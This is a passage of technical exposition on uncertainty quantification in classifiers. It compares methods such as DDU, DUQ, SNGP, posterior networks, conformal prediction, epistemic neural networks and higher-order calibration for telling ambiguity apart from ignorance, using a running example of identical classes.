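A classifier can report class probability as a measure of ambiguity and, as a separate measure of ignorance, the density of training data around the input or the input's distance from that data. Separate scores suit identical classes because density depends on where the training inputs lie. Coin-flip labels therefore cannot make it constant, whereas they drove the Gaussian process's output variance to zero. The mixture model that succeeded on the plane data also estimated the density of the inputs. But methods for neural networks usually measure density among the network's features, the internal values that its last layer turns into logits, and the labels influence those features.

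### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues call their version Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with cross-entropy, using an architecture that tends to keep different inputs apart.
2. Pass the training set through the trained network once and record the features of each input.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the features in each class, which define one Gaussian per class.
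4. For a new input, add up the Gaussians' densities at its features, weighting each by its class's share of the data. If the total is low, report ignorance and disregard the class probabilities.
5. If the total is high, use the entropy of the softmax output as the measure of ambiguity.

The density has to be checked before the softmax entropy because an unfamiliar input can have any entropy. One possible density cutoff is the value that 99% of the training inputs exceed.

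The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities through Bayes' theorem, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. But the settings that best describe the density generally don't give the best class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, probabilities from the Gaussians had an expected calibration error of 4.1%, compared with 2.2% for the softmax layer.

#### Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST to test whether the two scores separate ambiguity from ignorance. Half of its 120,000 training images are ordinary handwritten digits. The other half are blends of two digits made by a generative network, and each blend's label is drawn at random from the probabilities that an ensemble assigned to it. The OOD inputs were pictures of clothing. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for two older network designs and a residual network.

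| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy does about equally badly in all three networks, because blended digits have high entropy too. Density separates digits from clothing almost perfectly, but only in the residual network. The three networks differ in many ways, so the table does not show which difference matters. A closer comparison used CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the OOD ones. In it, a larger residual network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, reached 0.979 with spectral normalisation and 0.961 without it, so most of the benefit may come from the residual connections.

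Architecture also matters on larger problems. When networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, were tested on unfamiliar photographs, feature density scored 0.713 in a residual network and 0.543 in VGG-16. Gillis and Trappenberg list this sensitivity to architecture and training as a general weakness of methods that estimate ignorance from a single network.

Density should also rise with more data. In networks trained on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST, the average log density of test images was about −3 × 10¹⁴, −8 × 10¹³ and −1,300. The density rose as expected, but the enormous jump probably has little to do with ignorance. ResNet-18 has 512 features, and 2% of the data provides only about 240 images per class, too few to determine a 512 × 512 covariance matrix. The density can rank inputs within one trained network, but users can't convert its values into a spread.

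### Feature collapse

A network can map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Any density or distance calculated from the features is then the same for both inputs.

The usual way to prevent collapse is to require that the distance between the features of any two inputs be at least some constant times the distance between the inputs. A second, larger constant sets an upper limit, which keeps the features from changing too abruptly.

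A residual block can provide both limits. It outputs x + g(x), where g is a small network. If g changes by at most c times the change in x, with c below 1, the distance between two outputs is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance between their inputs. After L blocks, the lower limit is (1 − c)^L. Four blocks with c = 0.5 keep at least 6% of the original distance, so the output for a point at r = 1,000 would stay at least 60 units away from the outputs for training points within r = 30.

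Spectral normalisation enforces such a limit by capping how much each layer's weights can stretch any input. On Dirty-MNIST, however, Mukhoti and colleagues chose a cap of 3 by cross-validation. A cap above 1 does not guarantee any lower limit, so the theory does not explain the good result there.

For digit images, a lower limit cannot cover all possible inputs, because any continuous function from 784 pixels to 512 features gives some different inputs the same features. This problem does not arise for inputs in the plane, which have only two dimensions.

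### Two Gaussians in the same place

Suppose that the features are simply the two coordinates, and both classes have shape 5 and scale 2, as in the identical-class experiment. Each class's Gaussian is then centred near the origin with a variance of about 60 in every direction. The two coincide apart from sampling noise, and their combined log density is approximately

−5.9 − r²/120

This is −6.8 at r = 10, −59 at r = 80 and −8,300 at r = 1,000. A cutoff that 99% of the training points exceed corresponds to r = 23.2, so DDU would flag every OOD point in both test sets. Within that radius, a well-trained softmax layer would output about one half. DDU would then correctly report that points near the data are familiar but ambiguous and that points far from it are unfamiliar.

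The training points form a ring around the origin, with density highest at r = 6 and falling to zero at the origin. DDU would rate the nearly empty center of the ring as the most familiar place on the plane, because the Gaussian it fits peaks there. With 10,000 training points, the Gaussian predicts 83 within one unit of the origin, when the true expected number is 1.7. A more flexible density estimate would fix this.

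#### Why labels without information invite collapse

In practice the network learns its features, and when the classes are identical, training on the labels doesn't reward it for preserving any information about the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a related problem with two inputs, in which the label depends only on the sign of x₁. A classifier can ignore x₂, so the features it computes for an input with x₂ = 1,000 may not differ from those of ordinary inputs. They add that ignoring x₂ is right if it is the temperature of a distant planet but dangerous if it is a medical measurement. When the classes are identical, the label depends on none of the coordinates, so the classifier can ignore them all.

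When two classes are statistically identical, a network can reach the minimum loss of ln 2 whether its features collapse to a single point or preserve every distance between inputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is (q − 1) or q times the last layer's weights, depending on the label, where q is the predicted probability of the first class. At q = ½ these gradients cancel on average, and the weights tend towards zero. The features may therefore stay close to their random initial values, which can still carry a good deal of information about distance.

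Weight decay pulls the features of a plain network towards a constant, whereas in a residual block, x + g(x), it shrinks g and leaves the input x unchanged. Shrinking all the features uniformly does not by itself harm detection with Gaussian densities. If all features become ten times smaller, so do the fitted standard deviations, and the inputs keep the same ranking. Detection fails only if the features lose the relevant information altogether or become so small that numerical error swamps them.

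#### What could prevent it

An architecture with a true lower limit on sensitivity would prevent collapse whatever the labels are, because the limit does not depend on the loss. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds both an upper and a lower limit into the network instead of encouraging them with a penalty. There is also some evidence that residual connections help. On a two-dimensional toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, Mukhoti and colleagues found that feature density distinguished the data from the rest of the plane when the network had residual connections and spectral normalisation, but not when it was a plain network.

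Another option is to learn the features without class labels. Contrastive learning, for example, trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, so it is unaffected when two classes are identical. But the network also learns to ignore whatever the alterations change, such as colour or cropping, so an input that is unusual only in those respects could still go unnoticed. Mukhoti and colleagues mention contrastive features as an alternative but did not use them, partly because of the computation required. For points on the plane, the raw coordinates would be enough as features.

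Little direct evidence supports these remedies when the classes are identical. Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU only on classes that differ, and blended digits still require a network to recognise digits. Grefsrud and colleagues tested identical classes, but they did not include DDU or any other method that measures distance among a network's features. The predictions above therefore come from the form of the loss and the density, and an experiment could prove them wrong.

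### Methods that merge the two scores

#### DUQ

DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces softmax with one centre per class. If d is the distance between an input's features and the centre of a class, the output for that class is

K = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

where σ is a fixed length scale. Training applies a separate cross-entropy to each class's output, and each centre is a running average of the features in its class. The largest K is the confidence score.

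An ambiguous input can look unfamiliar to DUQ because cross-entropy pushes each class's score K towards the frequency of that class. A clear-cut familiar input can therefore score near 1, but the best score for an input from two identical classes is one half, which puts it 1.18 length scales from both centres. An OOD input at that distance gets the same score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that DUQ captures both kinds of uncertainty but has no formal way to separate them. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, still treats DUQ's score as a measure of total uncertainty.

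If the whole dataset consists of identical classes, every familiar input should score about one half, and a lower score could still reveal an OOD input. DUQ's loss also penalises complete collapse. If all inputs had the same features, they would sit exactly on their own centre, K would be 1, and the loss for labels of the other class would be infinite. But a partial collapse can still prevent detection. The network could keep only each input's direction from the origin and place every input 1.18 length scales from the centres. A point at r = 1,000 would then score one half, just like a point at r = 10.

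DUQ protects against collapse with a penalty that pushes the slope of the summed outputs towards 1. With two classes the sum lies between 0 and 2, so a slope of 1 cannot continue for more than two units in any direction, and the penalty cannot produce a score that falls steadily out to r = 1,000. The penalty clearly improved results on the crescent-shaped classes, but van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of it speculative. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to train to a reasonable quality at larger scale, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and uses spectral normalisation instead of the penalty.

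#### SNGP

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) proposes SNGP, which adds spectral normalisation to a network and replaces its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. On the crescent-shaped classes, either change alone left the network too confident away from the data, but combining them corrected this.

They justify the design with a worst-case argument. Outside the support, the true class could be anything, so the cautious output is the one whose worst possible loss is smallest. With two classes and logarithmic loss, the worst case for an output probability q is the larger of −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = ½. A model should therefore output its learned probabilities inside the support and uniform probabilities outside it.

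For identical classes, both parts of this rule give one half, the same problem as with training towards uniform outputs. SNGP has this problem too if a user reads only the final probability. Its Gaussian process gives each logit a mean and a variance and combines them much as the Laplace method does, so the variance has no effect on the probability when the mean is zero. The variance could still rise away from the data if the features do not collapse and the prior variance stays fixed, but a user would have to read it separately, which would make SNGP a two-score method.

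#### One detector per class

*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) reports two scores. Its classifier has one output per class, which estimates whether an input belongs to that class or lies outside it. A generative network produces artificial examples around the edges of each class, which count as outside it. The entropy of the resulting class probabilities measures ambiguity, and a weighted average of the outputs measures how likely the input is to be familiar.

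The scores do not separate completely when the classes are identical, because each familiar input is an inside example for one class and an outside example for the other. If real outside examples have weight λ in the loss, the best output for both classes is 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, an ambiguous familiar input gets a familiarity of 0.67, whereas a clear-cut one would get 1. Inputs near the artificial examples would score lower, so they can still be detected, but this depends on where the generator places its examples.

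### Turning density into counts

Density alone does not say how wide a belief about the class frequency should be. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, turn it into a Dirichlet distribution. An encoder network maps an input to a few latent coordinates z. A normalising flow, a flexible model with a computable density, then estimates the density of each class at z. The Dirichlet parameter for class c is

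1 + (number of training examples in class c) × (density of class c at z)

Where the density is zero, every parameter is 1, so the distribution is uniform. If two classes are identical and equal in size, their parameters are equal everywhere. The mean is therefore always one half, while the spread rises from a small value near the data to 0.289 far away. This is the target pattern, and obtaining it requires no OOD examples.

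The amount of spread near the data is less trustworthy because the formula converts a density into a count. It multiplies the density by the number of points and by a volume, which it in effect fixes at one unit of latent space. Suppose 10,000 training points have latent coordinates that follow a standard normal distribution. At the centre of the data, the formula gives the following.

| Latent coordinates | Implied number of labels | Spread |
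|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,592 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 40 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 |

The data are equally plentiful in every row. With ten coordinates, the measured ignorance would be almost as high at the centre of the training data as with no data at all.

Training can distort the count in the other direction. Charpentier and colleagues use an expected cross-entropy with an entropy bonus of weight 10⁻⁵. This is the evidential loss from the previous section with λ = 10⁻⁵, so its minimum corresponds to 100,000 labels at every familiar input. The encoder can approach that count by crowding familiar inputs into a smaller part of the latent space. Batch normalisation after the encoder limits the crowding by fixing the overall scale, but tight clusters can still form.

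A class's density must add up to 1 over the latent space, so it has to be low in most places. Charpentier and colleagues argue that this makes the model uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, but they take the encoder as given. If the encoder maps a point at r = 1,000 to a high-density region, the model will be confident about that point. The labels shape the encoder, so posterior networks can collapse in the same way as DDU when the classes are identical.

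#### Density in high dimensions

Estimating the density of the raw inputs would avoid the need for an encoder and therefore the risk of its collapse. This works well on two-dimensional data but poorly on images. Charpentier and colleagues note that deep generative models that use all the pixels sometimes fail to distinguish familiar from OOD images.

One problem is that density becomes a worse guide to familiarity as the number of dimensions increases. Take a standard normal distribution over 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Its density is highest at zero, about e^1,536 times that of a typical sample, yet practically every sample lies between 52 and 59 units from zero. An all-zero input would therefore get the highest density score, even though the data would contain practically nothing like it. The empty centre of the ring on the plane is a mild version of the same effect.

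A compressed representation reduces this difficulty but discards information. When the labels are uninformative, nothing ensures that the representation keeps what is needed to recognise an unfamiliar input.

#### Certificates

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2019), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, measure ignorance without density estimation. They fit a set of functions, called certificates, to the features of a trained classifier so that the functions output approximately zero for all the training data. A constraint keeps the functions different from one another and stops them from being zero everywhere. The ignorance score is the sum of their squared outputs. In tests that held out half of a dataset's classes, the score's area under the ROC curve was between 0.83 and 0.95, and it beat softmax entropy on three of four datasets.

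With linear functions and squared error, the certificates find the directions in which the training features vary least. On the plane data, the variance is 60 in every direction, so no direction varies least. A single certificate that measured the horizontal coordinate would give zero for a point 1,000 units straight up. Two perpendicular certificates would together measure r² and detect the point. The certificates don't use the class labels, but the features they take as input are learned using those labels, so the certificates could not recover a distance that the classifier had discarded.

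### Rules for declining to answer

Many applications need a decision more than a score. Pattern recognition researchers distinguish two reasons for declining to classify an input: an ambiguity reject, when several classes fit, and a distance reject, when none does. DDU's last two steps can serve as a rule for making these rejections.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.2. For a familiar input, declining is better whenever the less likely class has a probability above 0.2. When the classes are identical, this rule declines every input, familiar or unfamiliar. The reason for declining still matters, because resolving ambiguity requires a new kind of measurement, while inputs far from the training data require labels from that unfamiliar region.

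#### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction builds both kinds of rejection into one answer. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, test each class separately:

1. Choose a score for how typical an input is of the class.
2. Calculate the score for some training points of that class that had no part in fitting it.
3. Find the share of those points, counting the new input among them, that score no higher than the new input.
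4. Include the class in the answer unless that share is below about 5%.

For new inputs from any of the training classes, the answer contains the true class at least 95% of the time, whatever the data distribution. The answer can contain one class, both or neither.

Suppose the score on the plane is closeness to the origin, and each identical class has 1,000 comparison points. Both cutoffs fall near r = 18.3. The answer contains both labels for about 95% of familiar inputs and no label for nearly 5%. The remaining 0.8% get a single label by chance, because sampling noise makes the two cutoffs differ slightly. At r = 80 and beyond, the answer is always empty, so ignorance produces a visibly different answer from ambiguity.

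This success depends on which score is used. Guan and Tibshirani compared three scores in a simulation with ten features, where the two classes differed in one feature and the outliers had unusual values in another. The last two columns below give the ideal scores for identical classes when a third of the test inputs are outliers far from the training data.

| Score for a class | Outliers with an empty answer | Familiar inputs, identical classes | Outliers, identical classes |
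|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the class | 46% | Varies with position | Near 0 |
| Density of the class ÷ density of all training data | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Density of the class ÷ (density of the class + density of the test data) | 84% | 0.6 | Near 0 |

Dividing by the training density amounts to using the class probability, and it fails completely on identical classes because the score is the same everywhere. Guan and Tibshirani recommend the ratio in the last row, which they estimate by training a classifier to distinguish the training points of one class from an unlabelled batch of test inputs. This classifier can still learn where the outliers are when the classes are identical, so uninformative labels do not encourage collapse. The batch must contain outliers, however, because without them the ideal ratio is one half everywhere.

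Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) ran the closest experiment to identical classes for this method in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*. They repeated the simulation with a growing share of the training labels replaced by random ones. The rate of empty answers for outliers dropped sharply as the noise rose to 10%, then recovered.

The ideal ratios suggest a reason. Once slightly more than 5% of the points labelled class 1 really belong to class 2, those points set the cutoff, which falls from about 0.7 to below 0.2 and lets many outliers in. When the labels are completely random, every familiar input has a ratio of 0.6 and the cutoff rises again. A little label noise would then harm outlier detection more than completely random labels. The experiment does not settle this because the paper is unclear about which noise level makes the classes identical.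 Its formula implies 100%, but its remark that the labels invert as noise grows implies 50%.

Prediction sets also work poorly with small samples. With fewer than 39 comparison points in a class, Guan and Tibshirani's rule cannot exclude that class at the 5% level, because the new input counts towards its own share. If both classes are that small, the prediction set contains both labels even at r = 1,000, so a severe lack of data produces the same output as ambiguity.

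## Testing the distinction with repeated labels

The expected loss on a single label depends only on the mean of a second-order distribution, so single labels cannot show whether its spread is right. Two independent labels for the same input can. If the frequency of class 1 at the input is ν, both labels are class 1 with probability ν², and averaging over the second-order distribution gives

P(both class 1) = E[ν²] = mean² + spread²

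Therefore, when the mean is 1/2, the excess over 1/4 is the variance. The table shows this calculation for Miss Julie's three matches, assuming each pair of players meets twice with unchanged odds.

| State | Both class 1 | One of each | Both class 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even match: odds known to be even | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Strangers' match: uniform distribution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
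| Mismatch: one-sided, direction unknown | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The first label is class 1 with probability one half in every row, so telling the three states apart requires a second label.

The labels must be independent given the input. Two doctors who read the same scan separately provide independent labels, but copying one doctor's answer does not. Some labels, such as whether a patient recovers, can be observed only once.

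Pairs of labels measure the variance of the distribution but not its shape. An equal mixture of the frequencies 0.21 and 0.79 has the same variance as the uniform distribution, so it also gives 1/3. The two begin to differ with four labels, which are all class 1 with probability 0.194 under the mixture and 0.200 under the uniform distribution.

Detecting small spreads also takes many pairs. When the odds are known to be even, half of all pairs agree. A spread of 0.01 raises that share only to 0.5002, and the difference would reach two standard errors only with about 25 million pairs. With 10,000 pairs, the smallest detectable spread is about 0.07.

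### Joint predictions

*Epistemic Neural Networks* illustrates the idea with a drawing for which a network assigns equal probability to the labels "rabbit" and "duck". People might be divided about the drawing, or they might all agree on an answer that the network has not learned. A joint prediction for two people's answers distinguishes these cases, as in the first and last rows of the table.

An epistemic neural network makes joint predictions using an extra random input z, called the epistemic index. For each value of z, it outputs class probabilities. To get the joint probability of several labels, it multiplies their individual probabilities for each z and averages the products over z. If the outputs do not change with z, the predicted labels are independent. A deep ensemble is a special case in which z selects one of the networks.

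The paper's own design, the epinet, is a small network that takes z and the main network's features as input and adds its output to the logits. One part of the epinet is a fixed random function, and the other part is trained. The spread comes from the fixed part, which the trained part learns to cancel wherever there are labels. It does not come from observed pairs, because training uses single labels and ordinary cross-entropy.

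This design may suit identical classes better than an ordinary ensemble does. The best logit is 0 for every z, but the trained part cannot reach it by setting its weights to zero, because it has to cancel the random part throughout the support. Far from the data, the cancellation may fail, which would leave a spread in the logits. But if both parts were linear in the coordinates, cancelling inside the support would guarantee cancelling everywhere. The paper did not test identical classes, so this is only a prediction from the design.

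On ImageNet, a network with an epinet had a lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two of those networks. Adding the epinet left the loss on individual labels about the same.

#### The guarantee for decisions

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under the model's joint prediction. *Epistemic Neural Networks* proves that its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most

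√(2D)

where D is the expected KL divergence between the ideal joint prediction and the model's. If D is 0.0002 nats, the shortfall is at most 0.02.

Good individual predictions carry no such guarantee. In the paper's counterexample, they lead to decisions no better than random guesses. This is less dramatic than it sounds when there are many labels, because guessing earns half of the possible reward with two labels and 90% of it with ten.

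The bound holds only for inputs where D is small. Wen and colleagues draw all inputs from one distribution, so a low average loss on test data gives almost no information about a decision at r = 1,000. The ideal prediction there also depends on the prior. For identical classes, the ideal probability that two labels are both class 1 could be 1/4 or 1/3, depending on whether the prior allows the class frequency to change outside the support.

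#### Why the test inputs must repeat

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, use a bag of coins to explain why joint predictions are difficult to evaluate. Each coin has its own bias, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A model that treats every toss as an independent fair toss predicts single tosses as well as possible, but it never learns which coins favour heads. If a test uses ten tosses of coins picked at random from 1,000, there is a 96% chance that no coin repeats, in which case the model's joint prediction is also ideal.

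Repeating a single coin has the opposite weakness, because it cannot detect a model that wrongly treats all the coins as having the same bias. Osband and colleagues therefore pick two inputs at random and repeat them to make a batch of ten.

Most real datasets have only one label per image, which makes repeating images misleading when classes overlap. In one version of the ImageNet test, *Epistemic Neural Networks* crops and flips two images to create varied copies, and gives each copy its original's label. Copying labels does little harm when they are nearly certain. But if the classes are identical, two fresh labels for the same image would disagree half the time, while copied labels always agree. On ten copied labels from the two images, a model that correctly treated labels as independent coin tosses would have a joint loss of 6.9 nats, while one that wrongly assumed each image had a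 fixed but unknown label would have a loss of only 1.4 nats.

### Training on pairs of answers

A network can also learn from pairs directly. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, collect two independent labels for each training input and train a network to predict both, using cross-entropy on the pair. The title compares the network to a student who peeks at an expert's answer, which helps only a student who does not already know. The predicted variance for class 1 is

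V = P(first is 1) × [P(second is 1, given that the first is 1) − P(first is 1)]

With a mean of one half, this gives 0, 1/12 and 1/4 for the three rows of the table.

The guarantee requires the network to be calibrated on pairs, meaning that among all inputs with the same predicted pair probabilities, each combination of labels occurs as often as predicted. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to second-order calibration, their term for when the predicted mean and variance equal those of the true class frequencies across that group of inputs. V is then the average squared error of the predicted probability in the group, so at most a fraction β of the inputs have an error of √(V/β) or more. For example, if V is 0.0005, at most 5% of the inputs have an error of 0.1 or more.

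Another theorem for two classes drops the calibration assumption and uses held-out pairs to correct V. With a chosen level of confidence, the resulting intervals contain the true class frequency for at least a fraction 1 − β of random inputs. Johnson and colleagues state that β applies to the input distribution as a whole, not to each input separately.

The intervals can be wide even when a model correctly reports one half with no variance for identical classes. With 10,000 held-out pairs, an efficient version of the method would typically give an interval of about 0.5 ± 0.31 for 95% coverage at 95% confidence. A million pairs would narrow it to about ± 0.10.

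#### Results on images

The main test used CIFAR-10H, which has labels from at least 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These labels give approximate true label frequencies to compare with each method's predictions. Johnson and colleagues also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the centre of each image. A method passes if its predicted variance matches its actual squared error, both summed over classes.

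| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Evidential learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

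The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder version, but its networks disagreed no more than before. Training on pairs of labels gave much better estimates without making the class probabilities less accurate. The other methods were trained on the same labels as separate examples, so the improvement came from the pairing. All the test images came from the same source as the training images.

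#### Many right answers or an unknown one

Johnson and colleagues applied the same idea to a small language model that answered questions about the digits of π. Each question could be answered truthfully in many ways, such as by naming the digit, spelling it or saying whether it is even. A low probability for one answer could mean that the model had not learned the digit, or merely that there were many ways to reply.

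Their confidence score divides the probability of an answer by its probability after the model has been given that answer once. If the model has learned the digit, being given the answer doesn't change the probability, and the score is 1. If the model assigns all ten digits equal probability, an answer that spells out "seven" should score 0.1. An answer that says the digit's name has five letters should score 0.3, because that is true of three digits. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, these scores were 0.094 and 0.28. The score for "six" was less accurate, at 0.25 instead of 0.1.

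For a model calibrated on pairs, the share of answers that could never be correct is at most 1 minus the average score. The observed error rates were mostly within this limit. A calibrated model's score cannot exceed 1, but a few scores were around 10,000 or higher. These scores tended to occur when the first answer was malformed and unlike anything in the training data, where calibration provides no guarantee.

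### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from pairs of labels to any number. In its example, a model gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans that receive this prediction might all be unclear, or half might clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly show one that doesn't. A model is higher-order calibrated if its predicted second-order distribution equals the distribution of true class frequencies across all inputs that receive the same prediction.

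The model's expected entropy is therefore guaranteed to equal the average true entropy in the group, so its estimate of ambiguity is correct on average. Its mutual information is also guaranteed to equal the average KL divergence between each input's true class frequencies and the group's average frequencies.

Ignorance in this sense is a failure to tell different inputs apart, not a shortage of labels. A model that doesn't use a helpful feature can fail in this way even with unlimited data.

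The number of labels per input, k, limits how much of the distribution one can check. With two classes, calibration on k labels leaves an average error in the class frequency of at most 1/(2√k). This bound is 0.05 for 100 labels but 0.35 for two, which is too large to establish the whole distribution. Two labels per input are still enough to check ambiguity if one measures it by 4p(1 − p) instead of entropy, because 4p(1 − p) is twice the chance that the two labels differ.

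The number of inputs needed can also grow quickly with the number of classes and labels. For an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound proved by Ahdritz and colleagues calls for about 1,000 inputs per group with two classes and two labels per input, and about 13 million with ten classes and ten labels per input.

In an experiment, they trained an ordinary network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, then used half of CIFAR-10H for calibration and the other half for testing. They sorted the images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. Using more labels per image made the estimates of ambiguity more accurate, and using more than two clearly helped. The images with the most ignorance relative to ambiguity were mostly unusual views, such as close crops, that people recognised easily. Those with the least were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that divided the annotators.

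### Perfect calibration and no spread at r = 1,000

When two equally common classes are statistically identical, the true frequency is one half at every input, so it does not vary within any group. A model that always reports one half with no spread is therefore perfectly calibrated on pairs and perfectly higher-order calibrated. But it reports no ignorance at r = 1,000, the failure that Grefsrud and colleagues observed in evidential learning.

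A second model could give the same answer inside the support and a uniform distribution beyond r = 80. It would pass the same tests, because test inputs almost never fall that far out. Collecting more labels for each input would not help to choose between the two models.

The calibration procedure of Ahdritz and colleagues would produce the first model. It groups inputs by the classifier's output and gives each new input the distribution found for its group. An OOD input with an output of one half would fall in the same group as the familiar inputs and be assigned their spread, which is zero apart from sampling noise. The paper lists OOD detection as an open question.

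Collecting repeated labels at r = 1,000 would reveal the class frequency there, but the region would then no longer be unfamiliar. The labels also would not show whether the earlier belief had been reasonable. A uniform belief about the class frequency gives two class 1 labels a probability of 1/3, but if the true frequency is one half, both labels will be class 1 a quarter of the time. Checking the belief requires many unfamiliar regions or many separate problems.

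The Neural Testbed, a synthetic benchmark used in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, generates many problems, each from a different random network, but it draws test inputs from a standard normal distribution. Moving these inputs far from the training data would test ignorance outside the support, but the correct spread would then depend on how the random networks behave far from the origin.

### Epistemic calibration from single labels

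*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, June 2026) proposes a measure that does not need repeated labels. It groups test inputs by their whole second-order distribution. Within each group, it draws predictions from that distribution and computes their average squared distance from the observed share of class 1. A model is epistemically calibrated if this average always matches the model's reported variance.

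Let the reported mean be m, the reported variance V and the observed share s. The average squared distance is

(s − m)² + V

so the difference from V is (s − m)², whatever V is. Hoarau uses the same identity to prove that a model is epistemically calibrated exactly when the mean is correct in every group. The measure therefore does not test whether the spread has the right size.

Epistemic calibration is still stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model reports a mean of one half for two groups of equal size, with a narrow distribution for one and a wide distribution for the other, and the shares of class 1 are 0.6 and 0.4. The errors cancel under ordinary calibration, which combines the groups, but not under epistemic calibration, which separates them. With identical classes, however, the true share is one half in every group, so spreads of 0, 0.289 and 0.5 around one half would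 all be perfectly calibrated, even inside the support.

The method needs only one label per input, but many labeled inputs per group. For an ensemble of ten networks, a group is a region in the ten-dimensional space of their outputs, and dividing each output into intervals would leave most regions empty. Hoarau clusters the outputs instead and finds that about 200 groups work well for 10,000 test points, or about 50 points per group. With identical classes, sampling noise alone would then give an average error of about 0.005.

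On versions of CIFAR-10 where the task was to decide whether an image belonged to one particular class, dropout and a related method were among the best calibrated. A random forest was the worst of the methods that fit the framework. Given the identity above, this ranking reflects the accuracy of the means within groups, so it does not contradict the evidence that dropout's spread is unreliable far from the data.

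### Benchmarks with ambiguous and unfamiliar images

Standard test sets contain few ambiguous images, so they are a weak test of whether a method separates ambiguity from ignorance. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 MNIST test images with the highest predictive entropy and judged only 18 possibly ambiguous. Many of the others were clear digits that the network had not learned well.

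Weiss and colleagues therefore built a generator that produces images between two classes and labels each image with a probability for each class. Unlike the blended digits in Dirty-MNIST, these images are not selected with uncertainty methods. Selecting them that way could favour similar methods in a later test. They used the generator to make ambiguous versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They then tested 16 methods for flagging unreliable predictions on ambiguous, OOD, invalid and adversarial images (images altered to fool a network).

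The methods that were best at detecting ambiguous images did worse on the other three types, and vice versa. Ordinary softmax confidence did well on ambiguous images. A single score is therefore unlikely to work well for both ambiguous images and the other types. The test does not show whether two scores from the same model would be independent.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), addressed that question by testing 19 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve produce a second-order distribution, which they split into expected entropy and mutual information. They calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and was at least 0.88 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10.

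Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet, so models also know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The formulas themselves may explain some of the rest. Suppose an ensemble's logits vary by the same small amount s at every input. With two classes and a mean probability m, the mutual information is approximately

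½ s² m(1 − m)

Both this and the expected entropy are largest when m is one half. The two measures would then rank all inputs in the same order, even though the networks' logits disagreed by the same amount on every input.

Identical classes would produce the opposite correlation. If the mean predicted probability is one half at every input, expected entropy and mutual information add up to ln 2, so their rank correlation is exactly −1 whenever the spread varies across inputs, although the true ambiguity is constant inside the support. A strong correlation of either sign can therefore come from how the formula splits the total entropy.

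Mucsányi and colleagues also tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately. To test ignorance, they mixed ordinary ImageNet images with corrupted ones that lowered accuracy by 27%, and measured how well each method detected the corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis method did best. Much like DDU, it fits Gaussians to a network's features, but it also trains on corrupted images of the same severity. DDU did worst, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.675. The Mahalanobis method lost its advantage when the test images were more severely corrupted.

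To test the methods as measures of ambiguity, they compared each method's score with the entropy of labels from several annotators. Almost all the scores had rank correlations with this entropy between 0.37 and 0.46. The Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with annotator disagreement, which is useful in a measure of ignorance. When it was paired with the uncertainty score of an ordinary network, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.15.
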